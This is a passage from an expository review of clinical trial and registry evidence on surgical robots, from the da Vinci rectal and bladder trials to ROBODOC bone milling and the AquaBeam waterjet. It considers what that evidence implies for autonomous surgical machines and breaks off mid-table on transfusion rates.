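Rectal cancer surgery is the fairest test of the robot itself, because researchers have compared robotic surgery with laparoscopy (keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments) as well as with open surgery. The surgeon has to cut around the rectum deep in the pelvis, where rigid instruments are awkward, so the robot's jointed tips ought to help.

*Effect of Robotic-Assisted vs Conventional Laparoscopic Surgery on Risk of Conversion* (Jayne, Pigazzi and colleagues, 2017) reports the ROLARR trial, which randomised 471 patients of 40 surgeons in ten countries. The main outcome, conversion to open surgery, occurred in 8.1 per cent of robotic operations and 12.2 per cent of laparoscopic ones. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.4 percentage points in favour of laparoscopy to 9.6 in favour of the robot, so the trial did not show an advantage for the robot. The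 two groups did not differ significantly in complications, deaths within 30 days, or bladder and sexual function, and the robotic operations took 37.5 minutes longer on average. The planners had expected a quarter of the laparoscopic operations to be converted, but only about half that many were, so the trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit.

The surgeons' limited experience with the robot may also have hidden a benefit. To join the trial, a surgeon needed only ten previous robotic rectal operations, and many hospitals had only recently acquired their first robot. *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR* (Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the conversions according to how many robotic operations the surgeon had done by the date of each operation. It reports the result as an odds ratio, which is the odds of conversion with the robot divided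 by the odds with laparoscopy. The odds are the number of operations that convert divided by the number that don't, so a ratio below 1 favours the robot.

| Surgeon's previous robotic operations | Odds ratio for conversion, robot against laparoscopy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.43 to 2.17 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.27 to 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.84 |

These values are for a surgeon with 91 previous laparoscopic operations, the median in the trial, but laparoscopic experience made almost no difference. In the fitted model, each doubling of robotic experience roughly halves the odds ratio. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain, because the model is based on only 47 conversions and the interval for the effect of experience only just rules out no effect. It is plausible that the odds ratio falls with experience, since a surgeon with 30 robotic operations is still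 learning to use the machine.

The REAL trial in China avoided this problem by admitting only surgeons who had completed their learning curve. It compared robotic with laparoscopic surgery for tumours in the middle and lower rectum at 11 centres, and was the first trial to show that robotic surgery reduces the recurrence of rectal cancer. According to the European Society of Coloproctology's summary, *Robotic vs Laparoscopic Surgery for Middle and Low Rectal Cancer* (2026), cancer had come back in or near the pelvis within three years in 1.6 per cent of the robotic group and 4.0 per cent of the laparoscopic group. That is one fewer recurrence for about every 42 patients. Urinary and sexual function were also better after robotic surgery. Overall survival was 94.7 per cent in the robotic group and 93.0 per cent in the laparoscopic group, a difference that chance could explain.

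REAL is good evidence, but those percentages correspond to only about nine recurrences compared with 23. *Robot-assisted radical surgery for colorectal cancer* reports that the researchers randomised 1,240 patients and analysed 1,171, so they left out 69 patients, about twice the total number of recurrences. Another trial with the same result would make the finding much more secure.

The surgeons in REAL also converted only 3.9 per cent of their laparoscopic operations to open surgery, according to *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer*, while the surgeons in ROLARR converted 8.1 per cent of their robotic ones. The patients differed too, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the surgeon and the patient can matter more than the equipment. Silva-Vaz, Cruz and Tralhão (2026), in *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026*, recommend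 the robot for tumours in the middle and lower rectum at expert centres, but concede that nobody can fully separate the surgeon's effect from the robot's.

Pooling the trials strengthens the finding on conversions but adds little to the others. A recent meta-analysis of 15 randomised trials, described by Silva-Vaz and colleagues, found about half the risk of conversion with the robot (risk ratio 0.53, interval 0.38 to 0.74). Leaks from the join in the bowel, wound infections and urinary retention did not differ significantly. Another meta-analysis, *Perioperative outcomes of robotic-assisted vs. conventional laparoscopy for colorectal cancer resection*, found practically no difference in complications after rectal surgery (risk ratio 0.98). A pooled result on recurrence would largely repeat the result of the REAL trial, whose patients make up three-fifths of the 1,952 in *Resection quality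 and oncologic outcomes after robotic versus laparoscopic total mesorectal excision*, a meta-analysis of four trials.

Registries, which record ordinary practice, show much the same pattern. *Lower conversion rate with robotic assisted rectal resections compared with conventional laparoscopy* reports that surgeons in Norway converted 2.1 per cent of robotic rectal operations to open surgery, against 9.6 per cent of laparoscopic ones, but no other outcome differed. *Short-term outcomes in robotic-assisted versus conventional laparoscopic surgery for rectal cancer*, a larger population-based study, also found fewer conversions with the robot (9.1 per cent against 16.1). But surgeons using the robot less often removed the rectum with its surrounding fat intact, and an intact specimen is one sign of a good cancer operation. So fewer conversions don't guarantee a better operation in other respects.

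The robot helps less in simpler operations. *Robotic surgery: getting the evidence right*, an overview of the trials, cites randomised trials of groin and abdominal hernia repair in which robotic operations took longer and cost more, with no benefit around the time of surgery.

### Comparisons with open surgery

When researchers compare robotic surgery with open surgery, they change both the surgeon's tools and the patient's wounds, since robotic surgery makes several small wounds instead of one large one. The iROC trial of bladder removal for cancer has this limitation. *Cost-Effectiveness of Robot-Assisted Radical Cystectomy vs Open Radical Cystectomy* reports that nine UK centres randomised 338 patients, of whom 317 had the operation. In the 90 days after surgery, the robotic group spent on average 2.2 more days alive and out of hospital than the open group (95 per cent interval 0.5 to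 3.85).

Complications from the wound and from lying in bed differed more. *Robot-Assisted Radical Cystectomy with Intracorporeal Urinary Diversion* reports blood clots in 1.9 per cent of patients after robotic surgery and 8.3 per cent after open surgery, and wound complications in 5.6 and 16.0 per cent respectively. Smaller wounds could account for most of these differences. Catto, Khetrapal and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of robot assisted radical cystectomy with intracorporeal urinary diversion*, found no significant difference in recurrence or deaths after a median follow-up of 18 months, and called the clinical importance of their findings "uncertain".

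Women with early cervical cancer had worse survival after minimally invasive surgery, which leaves smaller wounds, than after open surgery. The LACC trial randomised 631 women to open or minimally invasive removal of the womb and surrounding tissue at 33 centres between 2008 and 2017, according to The ASCO Post's *Phase III Trial of Minimally Invasive vs Open Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy*. Houston Methodist's *Pivotal cervical cancer study finds open surgery superior to minimally invasive techniques* reports that, in the final analysis, overall survival was 96.2 per cent after open surgery and 90.6 per cent after minimally invasive surgery. Women in the minimally invasive group were four times as likely to relapse. As a result, guidelines changed to favour open surgery.

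LACC shows the risk of relying on short follow-up, because the 30 days that the FDA accepted for surgical robots would have missed the extra deaths. LACC can't be used to judge the robots themselves, though it is sometimes quoted that way, because only about one in six of its minimally invasive operations involved one.

### Bile duct injury

A well-known and serious complication of gall-bladder removal occurs when the surgeon cuts or clips the main duct that carries bile from the liver to the bowel, usually after mistaking it for the small duct that leads to the gall bladder. Steadier hands don't prevent that mistake, because it is an error of recognition. A robot that removed gall bladders by itself would have to tell the two ducts apart.

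In *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Kalata and colleagues (2023) examined insurance claims for just over a million older Americans on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. Within a year, 0.7 per cent of patients who had robotic-assisted surgery needed an operation to reconstruct the bile duct, compared with 0.2 per cent of those who had laparoscopic surgery. Overall complications within 30 days did not differ significantly.

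Surgeons may have chosen the robot for difficult cases, which would confound the comparison, and insurance claims contain little information about how inflamed a gall bladder was. Kalata and colleagues tried to correct for this by using regional differences in how quickly hospitals adopted the robot. Where a patient lives has little to do with the state of her gall bladder, so if injuries rise with local use of the robot, the robot is more likely to be the cause. The method fails if the regions that adopted robots early also differed in some other way that affects injuries, such as the skill of their surgeons.

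Inexperience is another possible explanation. Surgeons used robots for 0.1 per cent of these operations in 2010 and still only 5.2 per cent in 2019, so many of those using robots must have been new to them. If inexperience explains the excess risk, the excess should shrink as surgeons gain practice. The study is a good reason to question the routine use of a robot for an operation that already goes well without one, but it does not establish that the robot tripled the risk. The 0.2 per cent rate is the more useful benchmark for an autonomous machine, because surgeons already achieve roughly that rate with hand-held instruments in older patients. It would take thousands of operations to show that a machine matched it.

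### Malfunction reports

The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) found 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. In 14.7 per cent of the reports, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument had fallen into the patient, and in 8.6 per cent an instrument had moved or acted in a way nobody intended.

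A patient can't use these counts to work out how likely a malfunction is. That would also require the number of operations in which one could have happened, and the reports cover only operations in which someone noticed a problem and filed a report. If the robot's reliability had stayed the same in 2025, reports would still have risen by about 18 per cent, because surgeons did 18 per cent more da Vinci operations.

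Alemzadeh and colleagues also divided the number of reports by the manufacturer's count of procedures, but the number of reports is an uncertain measure of how often things go wrong. Hospitals don't report every fault, and a lawsuit or a critical news story can prompt a burst of reports about old events. A report of a death also doesn't establish that the robot caused it, since some patients die after major surgery whatever technique the surgeon uses. The reports are still useful for identifying what can break.

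### What carries over to autonomous machines

Much of the hardware record from decades of surgeon-controlled robots is relevant to how often an autonomous robot would break down. If a program moved the same arms and instruments, their joints would wear and their insulation would crack in the same way. The record is less useful for estimating how often a breakdown would hurt someone. A surgeon who sees an instrument drift can stop and compensate, and the record doesn't show how many faults ended harmlessly for that reason. A program would need to detect the same faults from its own sensors.

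The learning curve matters for any future comparison between machines and people. Surgeons who have done 30 robotic operations would be easier for an autonomous robot to match than surgeons who have done 100. The comparison should also include the results of hand-held surgery. In hernia repair, for instance, an autonomous robot that only matched a surgeon-controlled one would give the patient no better result than ordinary laparoscopy.

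The record provides no evidence about machine judgment, and ROLARR's design shows why. The researchers balanced the two groups within each surgeon's own patients, so every surgeon was expected to operate by both methods. That was a sensible way to test the equipment, but it meant that the same people identified the anatomy, chose where to cut and decided when to convert in both groups. A trial of autonomy would have to use the same robotic arms throughout, with a surgeon directing them in one group and a program in the other.

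Even the conversion rate depends partly on human judgment. The surgeons knew which method they were using, and they converted when they judged it unwise to continue. An autonomous robot could have a very low conversion rate either because it operated well or because it failed to detect when it should stop.

Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, expect judgment to be the hardest part to automate. They argue that surgeons handle unexpected findings, variations in anatomy and scarring from earlier operations with practical knowledge that may be "perhaps even impossible" for AI to replicate. The da Vinci's results don't test that prediction, because a surgeon supplied the knowledge in every operation. But the robot records the surgeon's movements as a by-product, as Yee and colleagues note, and researchers have used such recordings to train learned policies.

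## What happened when robots were allowed to cut bone?

Bone-milling robots have the longest record of any machines that cut people by themselves. In a hip replacement, the surgeon fits a metal stem into the thigh bone. Many stems are uncemented and hold only if bone grows onto the metal, so the cavity cut for them has to fit closely. Surgeons traditionally shape this cavity by hand. ROBODOC, a robot that surgeons first tried on patients in the United States in 1992, mills it instead. Its makers hoped that a closer fit would make implants last longer.

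Caetano da Rosa (2008), in *Operationsroboter*, traces the robot to an industrial IBM arm that a team under Russell Taylor, a pioneer of computer-assisted surgery, reprogrammed as a five-axis milling machine.

### From the scan to the milled bone

ROBODOC is a plan-executing robot, and a hip replacement with the early version went like this:

1. Before the main operation, a surgeon put two metal pins into the thigh bone as landmarks.
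2. A CT scan recorded the bone and the pins in three dimensions.
3. The surgeon chose an implant from a digital catalogue and positioned it inside the image of the bone. The software then calculated the cavity.
4. Once the surgeon had settled the plan, staff transferred it to the robot.
5. In the operating theatre, the surgeon opened the hip and fixed the thigh bone in a rigid holder.
6. The team matched the plan to the real bone, using the pins as reference points. Engineers call this step registration.
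7. The robot milled the cavity, which took about 20 minutes.
8. The surgeon drove the stem into the bone, put the joint back together and closed the wound.

Registration and the holder are critical because the robot follows coordinates. If the bone shifts after registration, the robot will mill the right shape in the wrong place. *Frühergebnisse nach computerunterstütztem Robotereinsatz in der zementfreien Hüftgelenkstotalendoprothetik*, a report on the first 51 patients at an accident hospital in Frankfurt, describes the safeguards. One sensor measured the force on the cutter, and another detected movement of the bone. The robot also compared the volume it had removed with the volume in the plan. The surgeon had to confirm each step before the robot took it and could stop the milling by hand at any time.

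The pins meant an extra procedure. In mid-1998 the Frankfurt hospital introduced a version without pins, in which the computer compared points on the exposed bone with a surface model made from the scan. *Robodoc at Berufsgenossenschaftliche Unfallklinik (BGU) Frankfurt* reports that this worked for 95 to 98 per cent of patients. The exceptions included patients with severe deformities after an injury and those whose existing implant needed replacing.

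### The randomised hip trial

In *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 154 patients to ROBODOC or to a surgeon working by hand and followed them for two years.

| Result | ROBODOC | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Operations abandoned for hand milling | 13 of 74 | Not applicable |
| Average operating time | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
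| Average difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Average tilt of the stem within the bone | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Patients whose new hip dislocated | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
| Repeat surgery for dislocation or a bad limp | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

The robot was clearly more accurate. Patients operated on by hand ended up with legs that differed in length by almost a centimetre on average, which some people would notice. The ROBODOC group also scored better on one of three clinical scales at six months and on two at one year, but by two years the groups did not differ on any of them.

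The ROBODOC patients, however, had more complications. The hip dislocated, meaning the ball slipped out of the socket, in 18 per cent of them, against 4 per cent of the others. When surgeons reopened the eight hips, they found a torn tendon in every one, from the gluteus medius, a muscle on the side of the hip that keeps the pelvis level during walking. Honl and colleagues believed that muscle damage during the robotic operation had caused the extra dislocations.

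They counted dislocations only among the 61 patients whose robotic operation went ahead as planned, and left out the 13 whose operations were converted after the system failed. Leaving out such patients can make a new method look better than it is. Here it makes little difference to the conclusion, because even if none of those 13 had a dislocation, the rate in the ROBODOC group would still be 15 per cent, about four times the rate in the other group.

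The trial was small, though. *Clinical, functional, and radiological outcomes*, a meta-analysis of randomised hip trials, lists one hospital and two surgeons, who reached the joint from the front and side, close to the gluteus medius. Surgeons in an earlier American trial of ROBODOC went in from behind, so the torn tendons may be partly due to the route Honl's surgeons used.

The way the team fixes the leg is another possible cause. Bach, Winter and colleagues (2002), in *No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty*, explain that the holder keeps the leg turned outwards and pulled as far as possible across the body, which might harm the muscles on the side of the hip. They tested this by filming 25 ROBODOC patients and 25 patients who had conventional surgery as they walked. Nobody in either group had a normal gait six months after surgery, and the loss of sideways hip movement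 did not differ significantly between the groups. This is somewhat reassuring about the average patient, but it does not contradict Honl's result, because a comparison of 25 people with 25 could easily miss a serious injury that affects one patient in eight.

Whatever the mechanism, nothing in the X-ray measurements suggests that the robot milled the wrong bone. It made the planned cavity more accurately than the surgeons did, but it needed a rigidly held leg and a clear path for the cutter, and the plan did not cover how either would affect the muscle. A more accurate mill would not have helped. The record of plan-executing robots therefore has to include both the cut and everything the team does to the patient so that the robot can work.

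### Ten thousand operations in Germany

The trial appeared in August 2003, nine years after German hospitals started using ROBODOC routinely. According to Caetano da Rosa, the Frankfurt hospital signed a purchase contract in May 1994, and TÜV Rheinland, a German testing body, certified the machine the same year. The FDA had not authorised its sale in the United States. By 2004, surgeons in Germany had used it in about 10,000 hip replacements. At the peak, German hospitals had around 60 milling robots, including machines from a German competitor, CASPAR.

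Caetano da Rosa describes early press coverage as euphoric and close to advertising. The Frankfurt hospital also said on its website that there were no complications specific to the robot. That could be true and still mislead patients, because the robot may make an ordinary complication, such as a dislocated hip, more frequent. A dislocated hip looks the same whether a robot or a surgeon milled the bone, so detecting an increase requires comparing rates between robotic and manual operations.

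German health insurers encountered the same difficulty when their medical advisers examined 44 complaints of malpractice. *Konsequenzen des Evidenzberichts und der Einzelfallbewertung der Methode Robodoc®* (2005) reports that the complaints covered the full range of problems that follow hip replacement, including nerve damage and dislocation, with no sign of any problem peculiar to robots. The advisers also reviewed the published studies and found signs of higher complication rates, but no proof that patients walked better or that their implants would last longer. The two findings are compatible, and the review is the better guide to whether ROBODOC was harmful.

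Patients pushed hospitals to stop using the robots. Erna-Maria Götz chose ROBODOC in 1997 after seeing it on television. The operation left her with permanent muscle wasting and a limp, and cut her walking ability by 80 per cent. Her surgeon refused to talk to her about it. In January 2003 she founded a group that campaigned to have the robots switched off. Critical reports in *Der Spiegel* and on television followed, and a large insurer commissioned an assessment, which in April 2004 described the method as experimental. On 4 May 2004 the German regulator also published a critical statement, and hospitals shut the machines down.

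Götz later described her operation as an act of aggression, in which something else had taken control of her. She had chosen the robot willingly, and she said this after it had disabled her and her surgeon had turned her away. So although her description sounds like the objection that machine surgery is wrong in itself, we can't tell from it whether she would have felt wronged by a robot that had worked.

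By 2008 nearly 200 legal proceedings were under way in Germany, and some patients had accepted five-figure settlements. American and German lawyers had also sued the manufacturer in California, alleging that it had used German patients as test subjects for a machine it could not sell at home. The court ruled that the case belonged in Germany.

The patient lost the best-known German case, *Urteil VI ZR 323/04* (2006), which was decided by the Bundesgerichtshof, the country's highest civil court. Her operation in 1995 took five and a half hours. The implant was positioned correctly, but the operation damaged a nerve and impaired movement in her leg and foot. An expert explained that fitting the new socket can overstretch the sciatic nerve even when the surgeon makes no mistake. The court held that her doctors should have warned her that a new method might carry unknown risks, but it rejected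 her claim because they had told her about the risk of nerve damage, which was the harm she suffered.

Hospitals had little reason to keep using ROBODOC. Conventional hip replacement was already reliable, one randomised trial of the robot had shown a high rate of repeat surgery, and no study had shown a lasting benefit. Honl and colleagues, who ran the trial, concluded that the technology needed more development before widespread use. Martin Börner, who had brought ROBODOC to Frankfurt, thought it might still be in use if the injured patients had kept quiet. Hospitals had made the mistake of adopting the robot on evidence that it milled accurately. Caetano da Rosa estimates that it would have taken about 15 years of results to show whether patients benefited, and no manufacturer could afford to wait that long for its first sales.

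### Robotic knees after ten years

Surgeons in other countries kept using ROBODOC, and those in South Korea built up the long record that Germany never had, mostly in knees. In a knee replacement, the surgeon cuts the ends of the thigh and shin bones and caps them with metal and plastic. The usual aim is a straight leg, in which a line from the hip to the ankle passes through the middle of the knee. Researchers commonly count a knee as an outlier if it is more than 3° off. Lee, Kim and colleagues write in *No Difference in Clinical Outcomes and Survivorship* that up to 30 per cent of conventional knee replacements are outliers.

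*A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* describes the first 100 ROBODOC knee operations, which Börner performed in Frankfurt from 2000. In 97 of them the leg matched the planned axis exactly, and in the other three it was within 1°. Börner had to finish five of the 100 operations by hand because of technical problems, compared with 18 per cent in the hip trial.

The randomised trials then tested whether straighter knees were better for patients. Song, Seon and Lee, in *Robot assisted versus Conventional Total Knee Arthroplasty*, followed 155 patients for more than ten years. The robotic group had fewer alignment outliers but no difference in clinical scores, complications or implant survival (how long an implant lasts before a surgeon has to replace it). Kim, Yoon and Park (2019), in *Does Robotic-assisted TKA Result in Better Outcome Scores or Long-Term Survivorship*,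 ran a much larger randomised trial. It also found no difference in function, loosening, implant survival or complications after at least ten years of follow-up, according to the review *New Technologies in Knee Arthroplasty*.

Another review, *Computer and robotic – assisted total knee arthroplasty*, lists Kim's trial, which had 724 knees in each group, and three smaller comparisons by Jeon, Cho and Yang. The numbers of failed knees in the table below are rough estimates from the survival percentages.

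| Study | Follow-up | Survival with ROBODOC | Survival by hand | Failures, ROBODOC and by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon, 2019 | 10 years | 98.8% of 84 | 97.5% of 79 | About 1 and 2 |
| Cho, 2019 | 13.5 years | 98.8% of 160 | 98.5% of 230 | About 2 and 3 |
| Yang, 2017 | 10 years | 97.1% of 71 | 92.3% of 42 | About 2 and 3 |

According to the review, only Yang's study found an improvement in implant survival. The difference was about three failures against two, in groups of different sizes. It looks large in percentages, but one failure more or less would change the comparison substantially.

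Jeon's study, *Robot-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty Does Not Improve Long-Term Clinical and Radiologic Outcomes*, has a different weakness, because the robotic and conventional groups received different makes of implant. It also did not find the expected gain in accuracy on X-rays, so better alignment with robots is common in these studies but not universal.

Most of these papers reached the same result, but they are not fully independent. Song and Seon, who led the trial of 155 patients, also co-wrote Lee and Kim's paper, which compared robotic, computer-navigated and conventional knee replacements after at least ten years and found no difference. Some patients may therefore appear in more than one paper. Kim's trial is the most important single result because it is the largest and came from a different group.

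The Korean record shows that a robot can cut the bones of a knee by itself and leave patients about as well off ten years later as a surgeon would. It includes nothing like the torn tendons in Honl's hip trial, so the harm in that trial did not result simply from letting a machine cut.

### Why straighter knees were not better knees

The trials may have been too small to detect a benefit. Conventional knee replacements last so well that there is little left to improve. If a robot halved the ten-year failure rate from 2.5 to 1.25 per cent, a trial would need about 1,800 knees in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is two and a half times as many as Kim and colleagues had. The trials can't exclude a modest gain in how long implants last. Their small size explains the results on function less well, because every patient has a function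 score but only a few have a failed implant.

The more likely explanation is that moderate errors of alignment do less harm than surgeons assumed. In Jeon's and Cho's studies, only about two in every 100 conventional knees failed. If 30 of every 100 were more than 3° off, which is the top of the range, 28 of those 30 would have lasted even if both failures were among them. If only ten were off, eight would still have lasted.

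A straight leg may also be the wrong target for some people, since plenty of healthy legs are slightly bowed. According to Caetano da Rosa, Ludwig Zichner, who for many years headed Germany's largest orthopaedic department, raised the same objection to ROBODOC in hips. He said that people do not come in standard shapes and sizes, and that the trouble starts when someone imposes a standard on an individual. If the plan is wrong for the patient, a robot will carry it out precisely, while a surgeon who misses it by 2° may do no harm or even some good.

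A knee can be perfectly straight and still feel loose or tight, because its feel also depends on ligaments and muscles, which are largely invisible on the X-rays used to measure alignment. *Imageless handheld robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty* (2025), a randomised trial of a hand-held robot, suggests that robots may help patients by sparing their ligaments. Surgeons had to release tight ligaments in 7 per cent of the robotic operations and 50 per cent of the conventional ones. Patients in the robotic group reported significantly better results, and serious adverse events were equally common in both groups. Sparing the ligaments is a more plausible cause of the improvement than a degree or two of alignment, though the trial doesn't prove it.

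The angle of an implant is a poor surrogate for patient outcomes. Within the range that surgeons normally achieve, improving it seems to do little for pain, function or the life of the implant. It also doesn't measure other harm from the surgical method, which is why good stem placement didn't rule out torn tendons in Honl's patients. Alignment is still worth measuring, because a knee that is 10° off would immediately reveal a failed registration. But a manufacturer that reports only accuracy has shown that its robot follows the plan, not that the plan, or the operation needed to carry it out, is good for the patient. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, a 2025 review, likewise finds evidence that robots of all kinds position hip implants more accurately, but no consensus on whether patients do better.

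### Newer machines

ROBODOC's successor, the TSolution One, divides the work between surgeon and robot in the same way. But the ten-year results all come from ROBODOC, and the TSolution One may perform differently.

The same manufacturer has since put the tool back in the surgeon's hand with the TMINI, a hand-held device for knee surgery that the FDA cleared in 2023. According to Lee and colleagues, it follows a plan from a CT scan and corrects for the movements of the surgeon's hand. The Mako arm similarly lets the surgeon guide the saw but keeps it within planned limits. *New Technologies in Knee Arthroplasty* cites comparisons in which surgeons using Mako placed implants more accurately than in conventional surgery and did less damage to bone and soft tissue, with no significant difference in early complications. If those results hold up, surgeons can get the accuracy while still making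 the cut themselves, which weakens the case for letting the robot cut alone. That case would then have to rest on something else, such as speed or cost.

Engineers call robots that cut by themselves "active" and those that restrain the surgeon's hand "semi-active". Most comparisons of robotic and conventional knee replacements group the two kinds together. Chen, Loke and colleagues (2025) note in *Survivorship in robotic total knee arthroplasty compared with conventional total knee arthroplasty* that hardly anyone had investigated whether implants last longer with one kind than with the other. For robotic knee replacements as a whole, they concluded that conventional surgery was non-inferior on implant survival, complications and pain, while robotic surgery brought "subtle improvements" in function. Researchers normally test whether a new method is non-inferior to the old one, but here the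 finding was about the older method, which usually costs less.

Comparing active with semi-active robots across separate studies would be unreliable. Patients with ten years of follow-up had surgery planned with older software, and often received older implants, whereas most results for hand-held robots are recent and short-term. A fair test would randomise patients between the two kinds of robot and use the same implant and the same target for both.

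The name of Medtronic's spine surgery system, Stealth AXiS Autopilot, suggests more autonomy than its publicity describes. Surgeons in Reston, Virginia, performed the first operation with it in April 2026, after the FDA cleared it for the spine that February. The operation included a fusion across several vertebrae. BriefGlance's *AI-Powered Robot Autopilot Used in World-First Spine Surgery* (2026) describes software that helps plan the operation, continuous tracking of each vertebra, and a robotic arm whose guidance stays aligned with the plan when the spine moves. This tracking addresses the problem of bone shifting after registration, which ROBODOC's surgeons handled with a rigid holder.

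The article does not describe the robot drilling or cutting by itself, which suggests that the Autopilot guides surgeons rather than replacing them at the cut. However, the text reads like a press release and is too vague to establish what the machine can do unaided. It also cites an 11-fold reduction in the risk of repeat surgery, but that figure comes from research on earlier robots, led by the surgeons' own practice. Long-term results for the new system are not yet available.

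## How have machines that carry out an approved plan on the prostate, the eye and the jaw performed?

Bone keeps its shape, so it is the easiest tissue to cut according to a plan. The prostate is more difficult to cut because it is soft, it bleeds, and it lies between the bladder and the rectum. It also surrounds the urethra, the tube that drains the bladder. In most men the prostate grows with age, and it can squeeze the urethra until urination becomes slow, frequent and uncomfortable. The growth is benign, so men have surgery to relieve symptoms rather than to survive, and they are the best judges of whether it worked.

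In transurethral resection, the standard operation, a surgeon passes an instrument up the urethra and shaves away excess prostate tissue by hand with an electrically heated loop. The AquaBeam cuts the tissue with a high-pressure jet of salt water, which motors move.

### How the waterjet works

The surgeon inserts the AquaBeam's handpiece through the urethra and locks it to an arm on the operating table. An ultrasound probe in the rectum shows the prostate on a screen. The surgeon outlines the tissue to remove, avoiding the ducts that carry semen.

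Innolitics' *AQUABEAM System*, a copy of the FDA's 2017 summary of the device, describes how the surgeon and the machine divide the work. The surgeon chooses the angles, width and depth of the cut, and the software turns them into a treatment profile. When the surgeon presses a foot pedal, the motors rotate the nozzle and move it along the urethra while the jet cuts. The surgeon watches the cutting on live ultrasound and through a small camera, and can raise or lower the pump's power with buttons on the motor unit. The FDA also requires the manufacturer to train doctors to override or stop the cutting.

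Once the jet has finished, the surgeon has to stop the bleeding without the machine's help, and this step turned out to be very important.

Experts describe this arrangement inconsistently. Khanna and colleagues put the AquaBeam at Level 3 on the LASR scale because it carries out the procedure without direct control, while Lee and colleagues put it one level lower. *Five-year outcomes for Aquablation therapy compared to TURP* (Gilling, Barber and colleagues, 2022) calls the jet "surgeon-controlled". *WATER versus WATER II 5‐year update* (Berjaoui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), written by several of the same people, describes "autonomous robotic execution". Both descriptions are defensible, because the surgeon controls where the jet may cut and whether it runs, and the machine controls every movement within those limits.

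### The WATER trial

The main evidence comes from the WATER trial, which Gilling and colleagues ran at 17 hospitals in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. They randomly assigned men with prostates of 30 to 80 millilitres to the waterjet or standard resection in a two-to-one ratio, and 181 men had surgery. Neither the patients nor the staff who assessed them knew which operation they had received until three years later. Such blinding is rare in surgical trials, and it is valuable here because the main outcome was the patients' own rating of their symptoms on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 35.

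| Result | Waterjet (116 men) | Standard resection (65 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent cutting | 4 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Average length of the procedure | 40 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Fall in symptom score at 6 months | 16.9 points | 15.1 points |
| Complications counted in the main safety measure, at 3 months | 26% | 42% |
| Loss of ejaculation caused by the procedure | 7% | 25% |
| Fall in symptom score at 5 years | 15.1 points | 13.2 points |

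The waterjet was easily non-inferior on symptoms, since the researchers' margin allowed its group to do 4.7 points worse than the comparison group, and the waterjet group did slightly better. The difference was too small to establish superiority. The machine cut almost seven times as fast, but setting it up and controlling the bleeding took up the time saved.

For the safety result, the researchers counted complications that needed at least drug treatment, plus milder ones that left a lasting problem with continence, erection or ejaculation. Complications that needed at least drug treatment were about as common with the waterjet (20 per cent) as with resection (23 per cent). Nearly all of the waterjet's advantage came from causing fewer lasting problems with ejaculation. That is a real benefit that many men care about, but it doesn't mean that the machine made fewer mistakes in general.

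It also doesn't show that automation caused the benefit. Gilling and colleagues attribute the loss of ejaculation after standard resection to heat damage to the ducts, and a cool water jet doesn't cause such damage. The surgeon also plans the cut around the ducts before starting. A water jet steered by hand might do equally well, and only a trial with such a jet could separate the effect of the water from the effect of the automation.

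Automation more plausibly explains how well hospitals new to the AquaBeam did. Fourteen of the 17 hospitals had never used it before, yet their patients did as well as men who had the operation that urologists have performed for decades. Surgeons did get some practice on 19 "roll-in" patients, whom the trial left out of its comparison, but that is only about one per hospital. The surgeons in ROLARR, the trial of surgeon-controlled robots in rectal cancer, were still improving after 50 operations.

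### Five years later

Symptom relief lasted in both groups. Gilling and colleagues also report that men in the waterjet group were 51 per cent less likely to need further treatment over the five years (6.0 per cent against 12.3). They counted both repeat operations and a return to prostate drugs as further treatment. Six of the 116 waterjet patients had another operation, compared with one of the 65 who had standard resection, but one waterjet patient started taking prostate drugs again, compared with seven in the other group.

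A patient would probably rather take a daily pill than have a second operation. The numbers are too small to prove that the waterjet leads to more repeat surgery, but they don't support the claim that it leads to less.

According to Berjaoui and colleagues, only 58 of the 116 waterjet patients completed the five-year visit, partly because the Covid-19 pandemic closed research departments and kept patients away. Follow-up in comparable trials of other prostate devices was around 60 per cent, so WATER isn't unusual, but its five-year averages cover only the half of patients who returned.

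### Bleeding in larger glands

A water jet leaves open the small blood vessels that a heated loop would seal as it cuts, and a bigger prostate has more of them. WATER II tested the machine on 101 men in the United States and Canada with prostates of 80 to 150 millilitres. The trial had no comparison group, and *Aquablation therapy in large prostates (80–150 cc) for lower urinary tract symptoms* states that the manufacturer sponsored it. Symptoms improved as much as in WATER.

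Bleeding was much worse than in WATER, where one waterjet patient in 116 had needed a transfusion. *Complication Profile and Safety Outcomes of Aquablation in the Management of BPH* (Triantafyllou, Arseniou and colleagues, 2025), a review of 47 studies, reports that six of the men needed a transfusion before leaving hospital and another six bled later and needed a transfusion or a procedure.

The size of the gland was only part of the explanation. The surgeons in WATER II didn't seal any vessels after the jet had finished. They pressed on the bleeding area by pulling a catheter balloon against the neck of the bladder. Surgeons have since gone back to cautery, using heat on the few places that bleed most. Chan, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta‐analysis on the safety and efficacy of Aquablation*, pooled 15 studies with 1,580 patients and compared transfusions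 by method:

| How surgeons controlled the bleeding | Patients | Transfusion rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling on a catheter balloon | 131 | 8.4% | 3.9 to 17.3% |
| A mixture of methods | 518 | 2.2% | 1.2 to 4.1% |
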